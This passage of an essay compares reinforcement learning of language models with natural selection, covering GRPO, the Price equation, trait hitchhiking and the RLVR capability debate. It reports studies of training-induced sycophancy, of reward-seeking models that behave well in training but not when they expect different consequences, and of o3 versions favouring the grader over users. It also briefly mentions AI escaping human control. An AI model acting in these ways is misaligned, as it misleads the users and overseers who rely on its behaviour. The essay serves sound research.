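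Daniel Hennes and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2020). Their method drops the factor pᵢ from the logit update, so a neural network approximately follows the replicator equation. They designed it for games in which the best move changes as the opponents learn. In these games, a player trained with the ordinary gradient may have nearly abandoned a move by the time it becomes useful, and then takes a long time to return to it.

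A network also differs from a table because all its answers depend on the same weights. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how training can narrow a model to a few strategies, derives an update that accounts for this, which it describes as "stochastic replicator-like dynamics". The change in an answer's probability is still proportional to that probability, but the answer's growth rate is now a sum over all the answers, each weighted by how often the model gives it, how well it did, and how strongly training on it affects the answer in question. A wrong patch can therefore become more common because it shares most of its code with a correct one. The equation also includes random terms for the variation in which questions and answers each training batch contains.

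### How mutation can follow a gradient

The comparison also works in the other direction, from mutation to gradients. Suppose a network has a single weight, and its performance rises by 2 for each unit that the weight increases. A mutation changes the weight by +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, so the mutant performs better or worse than its parent by 0.02. Now let the mutant replace its parent with a probability of 0.52 if it is better and 0.48 if it is worse. On average the weight moves by

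½ × 0.01 × 0.52 − ½ × 0.01 × 0.48 = 0.0002

If the slope were 4 instead of 2, the average movement would be 0.0004. The average movement is proportional to the slope, as in gradient ascent. With many weights, the average step points along the gradient, although the process never calculates the gradient.

This requires mutations to be equally likely in every direction and small enough that the slope stays nearly constant across them. The chance that a mutant replaces its parent must rise smoothly with the mutant's advantage. In a population, mutations must also be rare enough that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives, which is often not the case in large natural populations.

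Even then, only the average step is the same. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, estimates the slope from a random batch of examples, so its noise comes from the choice of examples. If two weights always help on the same examples, a batch that happens to contain many of those examples pushes both weights up together. Independent mutations don't produce this correlation. With large mutations the average step can differ too, because selection depends on the mutant's actual performance, while a gradient gives only the slope at the starting point. In Cziko's blood-pressure example, a large mutation might land on the better dose, while a small step up the slope would stay near the worse one.

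Frank generalizes this relationship with the Price equation. The covariance between fitness and a trait equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait. In the example, the variance of the mutations is 0.0001 and the slope is 2, which again gives 0.0002. Frank calls the slope a force and the variance a metric, because it determines how far a given force moves the trait. Adding a bias and random noise gives his general law:

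Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of parameters, M the metric, f the force, b the bias and ξ the noise. In natural selection, M consists of the variances and covariances of the traits, so a trait that doesn't vary can't respond to selection. Newton's method, which finds the peak of a function from its slope and curvature, uses the inverse of the curvature as M. Simple gradient methods multiply the slope by a constant. The training algorithm Adam rescales each parameter separately and adds momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward. Frank counts momentum as bias.

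Like the Price equation, the law only divides change into parts. It also covers Newton's method, which can run with one set of parameters, no variants and no randomness. An algorithm that fits the law therefore isn't necessarily a case of evolution in Lewontin's sense. The replicator equation provides a more specific link between reinforcement learning and selection. It implies that two equally rewarded answers keep the same shares relative to each other, which isn't true under ordinary policy gradients.

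### How GRPO turns attempts into updates

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement-learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Developers often use it for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or code.

The current model writes a group of answers, often eight, to each question in a batch. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. Many versions also limit how much one update can change the probabilities and add a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The updated model then writes new answers to the next batch of questions.

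Suppose that one of eight attempts to fix a bug passes and earns 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38. Some versions divide by seven instead of eight when calculating the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to +2.47 and −0.35.

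Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write out the update for a table of answers:

ℓ_c ← ℓ_c + (η/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ[1{aᵢ = c} − p_c]

Here G is the group size, aᵢ is the i-th attempt, Aᵢ is its advantage, and 1{aᵢ = c} is 1 if that attempt gave answer c and 0 otherwise. Because the advantages add up to zero, the p_c term cancels, and each answer's logit changes by η/8 times the total advantage of the attempts that gave it. With one success in eight, the logit of the successful answer rises by 0.33η, and the logits of the failed answers fall by a total of 0.33η.

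Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. If four of the eight attempts had passed, each pass would have had an advantage of +1, so a single pass has 2.65 times as much effect as each of four passes. This partly compensates for how rarely the model solves a hard problem.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that question from the outcome reward. Similarly, selection has no effect when every parent has the same number of offspring, because fitness doesn't vary and its covariance with any trait is therefore zero. The model's behavior on the question can still change a little, because updates from other questions alter the same weights and a penalty may pull the model back toward the reference model.

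Groups like this are common when a task is hard. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will produce eight failures in a row about 92% of the time. Even with 64 attempts per question, 53% of groups would contain no successes.

A developer can create differences among failures by giving partial credit. Suppose none of eight patches fixes the bug, but one passes six of ten tests and the other seven pass two each. The best patch gets a reward of 0.6 and the others get 0.2. After dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, so the best failure gets the same advantage as the only correct patch did before. This is useful if passing more tests leads toward a correct patch. If the patch passes six tests by a trick that can never pass the other four, training reinforces the trick just as strongly.

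Luck in sampling has an effect much like drift. In the three-patch example, the library call has a 10% share, so there is a 43% chance that a group of eight contains none. If such a group includes the full rule and some failures, the full rule's logit rises while the library call's stays the same. The library call then becomes less likely relative to the full rule, although both are equally correct.

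The same advantage usually applies to every token in an answer. If a correct patch also contains a needless comment, the algorithm makes both the repair and the comment more probable. Over many attempts, the effect on the comment averages out if patches without it succeed just as often, but the comment becomes more common if patches containing it succeed more often.

### Traits that spread with success

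Soubki and colleagues call this kind of spread "trait hitchhiking". A trait, in their sense, is any property that a scoring function can measure in a question and answer, such as politeness or agreement with the user. They treat each question-answer pair as a member of the population. Its relative fitness, ω, is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The Price equation then takes this form:

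ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

T is the average level of the trait and s is the score of an individual pair. If the trait is visible in the text, the same text always has the same score, so Δs is zero and only the covariance remains. In the three-patch example, suppose only the full rule comes with a comment. One unit step of the replicator equation would raise its share from 0.2 to 0.34, so its ω is 1.7. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.7 − 0.2 = 0.14, which equals the rise in the share of patches with comments.

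The second term can matter for properties inside the network, because training may change how the model represents a concept, so that the same text produces a different internal score. Such a change corresponds to imperfect inheritance in biology.

The paper's biological examples of hitchhiking are the long-tailed widowbird and a Soviet experiment with foxes. The widowbird is a poor example because the tail itself made a difference. In the experiment the paper cites, males with artificially lengthened tails mated more successfully. The foxes are a better example because Dmitry Belyaev bred them only for tameness, and within a few generations many also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

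Soubki and colleagues first used a table of 512 questions, each with 16 possible answers, to separate a trait from the cause of reward. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. Some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common where the correlation was positive and rarer where it was negative, as the covariance implies.

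Their main experiment with a language model trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with half a billion parameters, on four-option arithmetic questions. In five training conditions, each question came with a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no suggestions. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer, whether or not it agreed with the user. Each condition had three training runs of 100 updates. For each update, the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

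Each of the 512 test questions appeared twice, with a different wrong suggestion from the user each time. The researchers measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested the other one. This comparison keeps ordinary arithmetic mistakes from counting as agreement. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

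Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The effect was near zero in models trained with suggestions that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. At 50%, copying earns twice as much reward as guessing and requires no arithmetic.

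This experiment is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the one in the table. The reward rule did not include suggestions, but following them earned reward during training, so training selected for following them directly, much as a drought selects for deep roots. The harm appeared only when the suggestions became wrong.

In another experiment, the team tracked features inside a 2-billion-parameter model while it trained on grade-school word problems. They took 32,768 features from layer 12 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. They then chose five features whose activity correlated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. Because they trained only the layers after layer 12, a given text always produced the same feature activity, so any change in a feature's average activity had to come from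 a change in which texts the model wrote.

Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active. Most of this change came in the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The changes estimated from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with those measured directly, with a slope of 1.02. In the experiment with suggestions, the final estimates were within 0.033 of the measured changes.

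The close agreement is not very surprising, because the Price equation is an identity and ω is calculated from the model's probabilities both before and after the update. With the transmission term at zero, the two sides can differ only through sampling and measurement errors. In the table experiment, the largest final discrepancy fell from 0.024 with few samples per update to 0.005 with 64 or more.

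Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as accounting. Researchers can use it to attribute a past change to selection or transmission, but not to forecast the next hundred updates, because the correlation between a trait and reward may change as the model learns. They also suggest that hitchhiking could explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly in other ways. Their arithmetic experiments don't test this explanation.

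### Models of which behaviors training favors

To forecast which traits will spread, researchers have to make assumptions about how fitness changes during training. Suppose that a fraction x of a model's attempts use some way of thinking and succeed at a rate a, while the rest succeed at a rate b. The replicator equation then becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a − b)

If a and b stay fixed, the more successful way of thinking eventually takes over, even if it was rare at first. In practice, a model also gets better at whatever it does often, so a and b change.

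*Physics of RL* builds a model of this kind to study reward-seeking, which it defines as habitually reasoning about how to get reward and then acting on that reasoning. An AI model could get high reward without reward-seeking, in the extreme case by memorizing a good action for every training task. But a model that does reason about reward may behave well during training and badly when it expects different consequences.

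In the simulations, each attempt uses either reward-seeking or task-specific skills. Both approaches can reach perfect performance, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. On a single task, reward-seeking can win because it starts out more successful, or because it starts level and improves faster. If the task-specific skills improve quickly enough, they may take over before the model has practiced reward-seeking much.

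When training includes many tasks, progress on one can transfer to others. Reward-seeking then becomes more likely to win as the tasks become more varied, provided it has an initial advantage and its benefits transfer at least as well as specific skills do. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to win. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is nearly a straight line.

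The essay lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it puts every attempt into one of two categories and assumes that getting better at a task without reward-seeking doesn't help attempts that use reward-seeking. One commenter objected that arithmetic also transfers across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. This is a good objection, because it means varied training may favor general skills without favoring reward-seeking. The essay proposes testing its model on small language models in which researchers can set the initial success rates and measure the transfer.

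The starting point may matter even more in real training than the replicator equation suggests, because ordinary policy gradients give common answers an extra advantage. For two ways of thinking, the policy gradient gives dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²(a − b), so a rare way of thinking spreads very slowly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores "rich-get-richer dynamics" of this general kind. The group is interested in the tendencies a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins, since developers might shape them beforehand.

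On December 3, 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), it is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, a question people have mostly debated with qualitative arguments. The Price equation shows how much of a trait's spread came from selection. The new framework also aims to identify the pressures behind that spread, so that developers can change the ones that favor harmful traits. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models. It also predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

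Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning more often did what the grader wanted. The LessWrong user vigji tried the method during the ARENA course on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable answers isn't enough by itself to produce a measurable preference for doing what the grader wants, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3.

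## How reinforcement learning differs from natural selection

The replicator equation can describe how the shares of variants change in a population of organisms and how the shares of different answers change as a model is trained. It leaves out where new variants come from, how the reward changes individual weights, how variants affect one another and whether anything reproduces.

### Guided attempts and blind mutations

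Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism, whereas an agent's attempts come from a policy that earlier rewards have shaped. After training has rewarded the model for applying the full leap-year rule, it may also start to check century years in other date calculations.

Part of what seems to distinguish reinforcement learning from natural selection is just heredity. A policy that repeats its past successes resembles a population of birds after a round of selection for long tails, when more chicks hatch with long tails because more of them have long-tailed parents. The model also samples its eight attempts at a patch at random, regardless of which will pass.

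A language model already knows a great deal when reinforcement learning begins, because in pretraining it learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, contrast this with programs that learned Go or Atari games from scratch. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so random text would practically never earn a reward. Pretraining makes success possible by restricting attempts to sensible text. It also limits exploration, because an attempt far outside the model's usual range is probably nonsense and earns nothing.

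In Kronfeldner's terms, variation and selection are coupled in a language model, because what the model has learned about good answers influences what it tries next. Genetic mutations are not guided by any comparable knowledge of the problem.

### What a reward reveals about each weight

Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so one animal's death doesn't show which of its genes was at fault. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation to calculate a separate change for every weight in the network. Estimating the slopes for a billion weights by testing one mutation at a time would take at least a billion tests. Backpropagation finds all the slopes for one answer with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

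However, these slopes show how each weight affects the probability of the answer, and not how it affects the reward. For an answer y to a question x, the basic update is

Δθ ∝ A ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ is the list of weights, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and A is the answer's advantage. The only information about success is A, a single number for the whole answer. In this respect the reward is as coarse as survival, which is why a needless comment can spread along with a correct patch.

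Comparing several attempts helps to separate the useful parts from the useless ones. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and some feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of the attempts with that feature gives a total proportional to

k⁺/n − (k⁻)/(G − n)

Training favors a feature that is more common among successes than among failures. If two of eight patches pass, and a pointless change appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures, the difference in frequency is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so training makes the change less likely.

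*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones in full. In the patch example, rejection fine-tuning would reinforce the pointless change because it appears in a successful attempt. In the paper's experiment, models trained with rejection fine-tuning made many more invalid steps than models trained with GRPO.

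Sexual reproduction does something similar for genes by reshuffling them in each generation, so a useful gene appears alongside many different combinations of other genes and its own effect eventually shows in the averages. The gradient makes reinforcement learning much more efficient than natural selection, but in both processes the contribution of each part has to be worked out from whole successes and failures.

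### Shared weights and genes with several effects

A network uses the same weights for all its answers, so an update that improves its date calculations can also make it better or worse at writing French or solving equations.

Many genes also have several effects, which biologists call pleiotropy. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against severe malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. If weights correspond to genes, side effects in a network are an extreme form of pleiotropy, because in many networks nearly every weight is used to compute every answer.

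The comparison works less well if the answers correspond to organisms, as they do in the replicator equation. Rewarding an answer to one question can immediately change the model's answers to questions that weren't in the batch, whereas breeding long-tailed birds on one island doesn't lengthen the tails of birds on another. These changes can speed up learning, since a lesson may transfer to many problems at once, but they can also damage abilities that the current rewards don't test.

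### Nothing reproduces

The training algorithm uses a patch to adjust the network's weights and then no longer uses it. Later patches come from the adjusted network, so a patch has no offspring. Godfrey-Smith's definition of evolution by natural selection requires differences in reproduction, so this process does not meet it.

The best defence of comparing reinforcement learning to natural selection is that the shares of different behaviours can change in the same way without reproduction, as with a rat's lever presses. This is good enough for working out how quickly one kind of answer will replace another, but it fails where family lines matter. A gene that harms the animal carrying it can still spread if it is copied more often, whereas an answer can spread only if the training update makes it more probable.

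When the last bird with a certain gene dies, the gene is gone unless a mutation produces it again. A model, by contrast, can in principle always return to an abandoned answer, because the softmax function never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. In practice, an answer with a probability of one in a billion won't appear during any ordinary training run, so training can't reward it.

### Whether training creates new behavior

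Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so researchers disagree about whether it ever teaches the model something new or only makes existing behavior more common. Most of their experiments use tasks with checkable answers, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They compare the trained model with the base model, the same model before reinforcement learning.

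Developers seldom publish all their pretraining data, so outsiders usually find it hard to know what a base model has already learned. To avoid this problem, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, on public data. The data included three collections of mathematics problems with worked solutions, two in different styles of code and one in ordinary language. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the models on grade-school word problems and tracked which style they used.

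The models quickly settled on one style and largely dropped the others. They usually kept the style that had been most accurate, but not always. One small model began with 62% of its answers in one code style and 28% in the other, then switched almost entirely to the rarer, more accurate one. A second model, pretrained on twice as much data in the first style, began with similar shares but settled on the less accurate style and ended up with a lower score. The 1-billion-parameter models tended to end up using ordinary language.

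This looks much like selection among existing variants, and it shows that selection can leave an inferior one dominant. The training also improved results on harder problems from outside the training set, so the models had gained more than a preferred format. *Echo Chamber* did not establish whether the models could now solve problems they could not solve before.

To answer that question, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

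Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare models on mathematics, code and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
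|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Average accuracy can rise while the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts falls. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to 0.05%, average accuracy rises from 2% to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls to 12%.

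Yue and colleagues found that a base model solved 23 of 30 competition problems in repeated attempts, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. Because so many attempts could produce correct answers by luck, they read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In a set of grade-school problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems that the base model had answered correctly. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can reach.

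### Replies from longer training and combined skills

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 project from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with measures to keep its answers varied. The project reported that the trained model solved problems that the base model could not solve even with many attempts.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two ProRL models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both it and the base model solved another 2,388. An unchanged model tested twice would gain and lose roughly equal numbers of questions by luck, so luck is unlikely to explain such an uneven result.

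The results differed widely between tasks. On one graph-coloring task, the first ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts and the base model on 12%, but both solved every question given 2,048 attempts. In three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training therefore extended what the model could solve on some tasks, but the overall number of solvable questions fell.

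Other researchers studied whether models can form new skills by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue from experiments with string transformations that a model can learn to combine two operations it already knows. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on problems made of two linked questions also helps with problems made of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69% accuracy on the three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These averages don't show whether the base models could have solved the same problems with enough attempts.

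Reinforcement learning does not automatically teach a model to combine its skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), it improved separate mathematical skills but gave no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle expressions with unfamiliar structures and larger sets of numbers, but still had difficulty with some lopsided structures.

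The clearest evidence for new behavior comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace groups of letters with single letters. For example, the model might turn "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". The researchers rewarded it only for reaching the correct final letter and limited each answer to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

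The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. During reinforcement learning, it first became better at single steps and later began to merge them, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". It reused these shortcuts on new problems and could then solve hard ones within 16 attempts. A similar experiment on simplifying logic circuits also produced reusable shortcuts in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model.

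The pretrained model could already perform every step in the shortcuts, so only the combination was new. Natural selection also builds on what already exists. The experiment resembles cumulative selection because training first made the single steps reliable, and the shortcuts then developed from them.

### The state of the evidence in 2026

Some recent studies still support the view that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 word problems that a model got wrong before a short training run and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also found that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes what a model writes without reshaping how it represents arithmetic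 errors internally.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further, claiming decisive proof that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do, but its evidence is weaker. In a test on 30 problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem. The totals also don't show whether the model solved some new problems while failing others it had solved before.

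Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems and found that the model learned early in training to solve some that the base model had failed 256 times, but later lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Once the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it can almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. On two sets of hard problems, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

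The team then trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such groups, so they gave every failure a negative value, which makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for other answers. On the harder tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's level. A refined version that concentrated on problems the model rarely or never solved got 19 of 30 competition problems right within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for a model trained with standard GRPO. However, the refined version had a slightly lower pass@1 than the GRPO model.

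Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead gave the model outside help. In each of three rounds, they trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain was large for so little data, but the new methods came from the teacher. The biological counterpart would be an immigrant bringing a useful gene into a population, where selection then spreads it.

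Most of the gain from amplification can come from a small share of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its trained version on 120 competition problems. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" raised accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

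The base model could therefore write almost all of a better solution but made a few damaging choices. Making the base model favor its most probable answers did not help on these problems, so reinforcement learning had done more than strengthen existing preferences. The mixed system also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model (67.5% against 61.4%).

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as "new". It makes more sense to call an answer new if the base model would not have found it in any practical number of attempts than to require that it was previously impossible. A softmax model gives every possible answer some probability, so under the stricter standard every improvement is only amplification, as is the result of Dawkins's program, whose target string was possible from the start. In most of these experiments, training rarely reached answers that were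 new in the practical sense, and it often made some rare solutions harder to find. But training can build new methods when the model already knows the parts, the task requires combining them, and partial mastery earns rewards along the way. Nearly all this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the findings may not hold for the much larger training runs of leading companies.

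### Three ways to apply the evolutionary comparison

Writers who compare the whole of AI development with the history of our species disagree about which part of that development corresponds to evolution.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares all training by gradient descent to human evolution. Training takes enormous amounts of data and computing power and stores its results in the weights, much as evolution took billions of years and stored its results in DNA. Human learning corresponds to in-context learning, since both can produce a new skill from an explanation or a few examples. This would explain why training a network takes so much more text than a child hears, because the child starts with what evolution has already provided.

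Buckman acknowledges two problems. Language models have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while a model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the alternative of comparing training to learning within one lifetime, and the designers' work to evolution. Natural selection produced the brain's structure and learning rules, while people choose a neural network's structure and training algorithm. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed, writing that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm that then operates during a lifetime. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope has made a similar case.

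The choice between these two comparisons depends largely on how much of an adult mind comes from the genes. Byrnes notes that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning a smaller role than he does. The genome can't specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, which favors Byrnes's view of what the weights correspond to. But a finished language model also resembles a newborn, because its weights are fixed, as genes are, and it can still learn from its context.

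Hendrycks argues that selection acts on whole AI products. Developers release different models, and users and companies keep some and drop others. Successful models influence their successors, which may reuse their code and training data or learn from their answers. This comes closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions than training a single network does, because there are many models and some have descendants.

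Selection among AI systems need not favor selfish or dominating ones, however. Boudry and Friederich compare it to domestication, in which people deliberately choose traits such as obedience. They agree that AI systems that escaped human control and reproduced by themselves would be dangerous. Heredity is also less clear in AI systems than in animals, since a developer can combine ideas from many models or deliberately remove a trait from the next version.

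In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to show that selection among copies can favor different behavior than ordinary reward does. Each copy of an agent chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, and only those that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

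A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of success, 80%. But if every copy does so, the whole family line dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Suppose that each successful copy has two offspring, and a fraction f of the copies choose the task. The long-run growth rate per generation is then

0.8 ln(2f) + 0.2 ln(2(1 − f))

The line grows fastest at f = 0.8, by about 21% per generation, although each copy succeeds only 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same rewards and small updates would instead push f toward 1, following the replicator equation, because the average reward is 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for the rule. The results differ because this kind of training responds to average reward, while natural selection selects against a strategy that sometimes wipes out the whole line.

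Brennan and colleagues point out that the result depends on shared conditions, all-or-nothing reproduction and exact shares. Real companies don't copy an agent each time it succeeds. But copies of a released model share some risks, because one serious failure can lead a company to withdraw all of them. For cases where a single violation can end a deployment, they consider a fixed prohibition, which would prevent the violation but could do harm if it is mistaken.

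### From human evolution to the goals of trained systems

Writers on AI safety often use human evolution to argue that training may not produce the goals that developers intend. Natural selection favored humans who reproduced, yet humans don't simply want to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, training favors models that earn reward, but a trained model may not simply want reward, or whatever the reward was meant to measure. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* makes the general point that selecting for success at some thing X "doesn't necessarily produce thing-X-wanters".

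Natural selection favored reproduction in the sense that genes spread when their effects led to more copies in later generations, often through help for relatives as well as through children, but nobody chose reproduction as the target. Brennan and colleagues also cite economic research showing that selection need not favor a direct preference for reproductive success, especially when animals have limited information or face shared risks.

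People don't simply want to reproduce. Many want children, but they also want sex, food, friendship and respect, and they use contraception. For most of human history, a desire for sex led to children whether or not anyone wanted them. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have given them a desire for it. Desires for things that usually led to descendants worked well enough, and the difference between wanting those things and wanting to reproduce became obvious only when conditions changed.

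The step from humans to AI is the weakest part of the argument. But concluding only that a trained system may lack the goal it was selected for doesn't require an exact comparison between training and evolution. One example is enough to show that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee a desire for it. Byrnes accepts that, in reinforcement learning generally, a model trained on a reward need not have the goal of maximizing it, or even know what the reward is.

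A stronger conclusion, that trained systems will probably have different goals, does require Buckman's comparison, because it assumes that training shapes a model's goals in much the same way as evolution shaped ours. But the two processes differ in relevant ways. A genome influences adult goals indirectly, through years of growth and learning, while gradient updates directly change the network that chooses the actions. Evolution also got little information from each life, while a developer can reward millions of actions and test the results. Finally, a language model can learn what a reward is from its pretraining data, so it could pursue reward in a way that our ancestors could not have pursued genetic fitness.

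If training is like learning within a lifetime, the relevant evidence is how people respond to rewards as they grow up. A child who enjoys sugar usually comes to want sweets, not the brain activity that makes them pleasant. This too suggests that a trained system may not want reward itself, but it predicts goals closer to the rewarded activities than the contraception example does. Selection among released models doesn't support the inference at all, because it favors models that people adopt, whatever goals training has given them.

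Commenters in the LessWrong thread disagree about how much weight to give the comparison with evolution. One lists parallels, for example that networks lose old skills when they train on new tasks, much as species lose structures they no longer need. Another replies that such parallels are easy to find afterwards, and that the brain has been a better source of ideas for neural networks. Evolution and training also favor different solutions, because a mutation can have its effect through a very long chain of events in the body, while a network has to reach its output in a limited number of steps.

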